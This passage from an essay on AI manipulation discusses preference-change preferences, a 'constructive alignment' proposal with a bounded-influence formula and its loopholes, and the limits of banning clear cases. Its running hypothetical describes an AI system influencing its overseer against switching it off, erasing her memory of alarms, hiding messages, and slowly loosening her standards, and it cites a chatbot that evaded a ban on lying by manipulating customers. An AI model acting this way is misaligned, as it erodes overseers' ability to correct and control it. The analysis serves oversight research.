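If researchers can't define manipulation for everybody, perhaps each person can decide which influences she accepts. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference that could help. A *meta-preference* is about which preferences to have, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want to smoke. A *preference-change preference* is about how preferences form. The smoker might be happy to lose the urge through willpower but not through messages hidden in her music, even though she would stop smoking either way.

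This has an advantage over most of the definitions Byrnes considers, because it lets people object to a method without comparing its results with some ideal. It also exposes a difficulty with ideal reflection, since choosing the ideal conditions already means relying on somebody's meta-preferences. Theorists often assume that ideal reflection is calm and fully informed, but Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

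Before her first shift, the night reviewer could write down which changes she would accept. She might accept learning from incidents she can check in the log, but refuse to let the system advise her on whether to switch it off. Her employer could then enforce these choices even if she later changed her mind.

But she can only refuse methods she understands. If she had thought about it beforehand, she would probably have accepted friendly conversation. Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, uses his example to warn that stated preferences and meta-preferences aren't enough, since people may approve of something without knowing what it will do. A system could also change her preferences about being changed, and then truthfully report that she has no objection.

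*Constructive alignment*, a proposal by Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, combines several tests. They treat influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and try to keep it within limits. They extend the mathematics that Carroll and colleagues used for Bob, adding a record of what the person believes and of how the system presents information to her. The system should then improve the person's wellbeing subject to five constraints:

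- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants, her goals, her identity and her values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't make her more mistaken, on average, about the facts that shape her preferences.
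- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement is a form of ratification, because the person judges the outcome by the preferences she has at the end. Bob would therefore pass the test as a contented conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran rely on the other constraints to prevent this, and epistemic integrity probably would, since conspiracy theories tend to be false. Epistemic integrity could also distinguish Bob from Diana, whose trainer got her off the couch without deceiving her, which none of the formulas that Carroll and colleagues compared could do. But someone has to know the truth to measure the error, and the reviewer and the system may disagree about the very fact in question, such as whether the copying is harmless.

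Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. If $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, the system's influence at that time is

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's behaviour, $\pi_0$ is a baseline behaviour, $E$ is an average over what might happen, and $d$ measures the distance between the two averages. The distance must never exceed a maximum, and its total over the whole period must stay within a budget.

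Suppose the night reviewer's concern about copied files would stay at 8 out of 10 under the baseline, and the system lowers it to 7. The distance is 1 every night, so a budget of 30 runs out after thirty nights, even though she changed only once. The formula measures the distance but not the reason for it, so the budget would run out just as fast if she had lowered her concern because she learned that one alarm was faulty.

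The formula also has a loophole, because it compares only averages. Suppose the system is equally likely to raise her concern to 10 or lower it to 6. The average is still 8, so the formula records no influence, although the system is certain to change her level of concern. Comparing how likely each outcome is would fix this.

The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, because a good teacher is supposed to change people. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They describe their constraints as one possible set, and leave others to decide the limits, the baseline and how to measure preferences. Their proposal does make these disputed choices visible, so that people can argue about them before building a system.

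### Banning the clear cases

A practical reply is that lawmakers can ban the obvious cases of manipulation without a complete definition of it. Courts punish fraud without settling exactly where salesmanship ends. Secretly erasing an overseer's memory, hiding messages in the images she looks at, or falsely telling her that an alarm was only a test is wrong on any reasonable account. The EU has taken roughly this approach, with a broad ban that leaves regulators to work out borderline cases over time.

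Rules can also avoid the word "manipulation". A company could forbid its AI system from editing its own logs or talking to its overseer outside a recorded channel, and forbid its developers from training the system on the overseer's ratings. People can check whether the company followed these rules without deciding whether the system manipulated the overseer.

This reply seems right about the law, but it is less reassuring about a system that looks for ways around the rules. When researchers stopped the booking chatbot from learning to lie about tickets, it learned to talk customers out of travelling. A ban on clear cases of manipulation could similarly push a capable system towards unclear ones. Regulators can extend a rule after somebody finds a new trick, but an AI system may be able to try many tricks before they act.

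Enforcement is also harder when the victim has forgotten. Under the AI Act, a person affected by a banned practice can complain to a regulator. The night reviewer can't complain about an alarm she doesn't remember, and a reviewer who no longer minds copied files won't want to complain. Anyone else with grounds to suspect a violation may also complain, but they would need evidence from a source other than the reviewer.

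Slow influence may never produce a clear case of manipulation. Each night's conversation could be friendly, accurate and lawful, yet after a year the reviewer might approve restarts she would once have refused. Her employer doesn't have to prove manipulation before acting. If staged incidents show that her standards have changed and she can't explain why, someone else should decide about restarts for now, even if nobody can tell whether the system advised or manipulated her.
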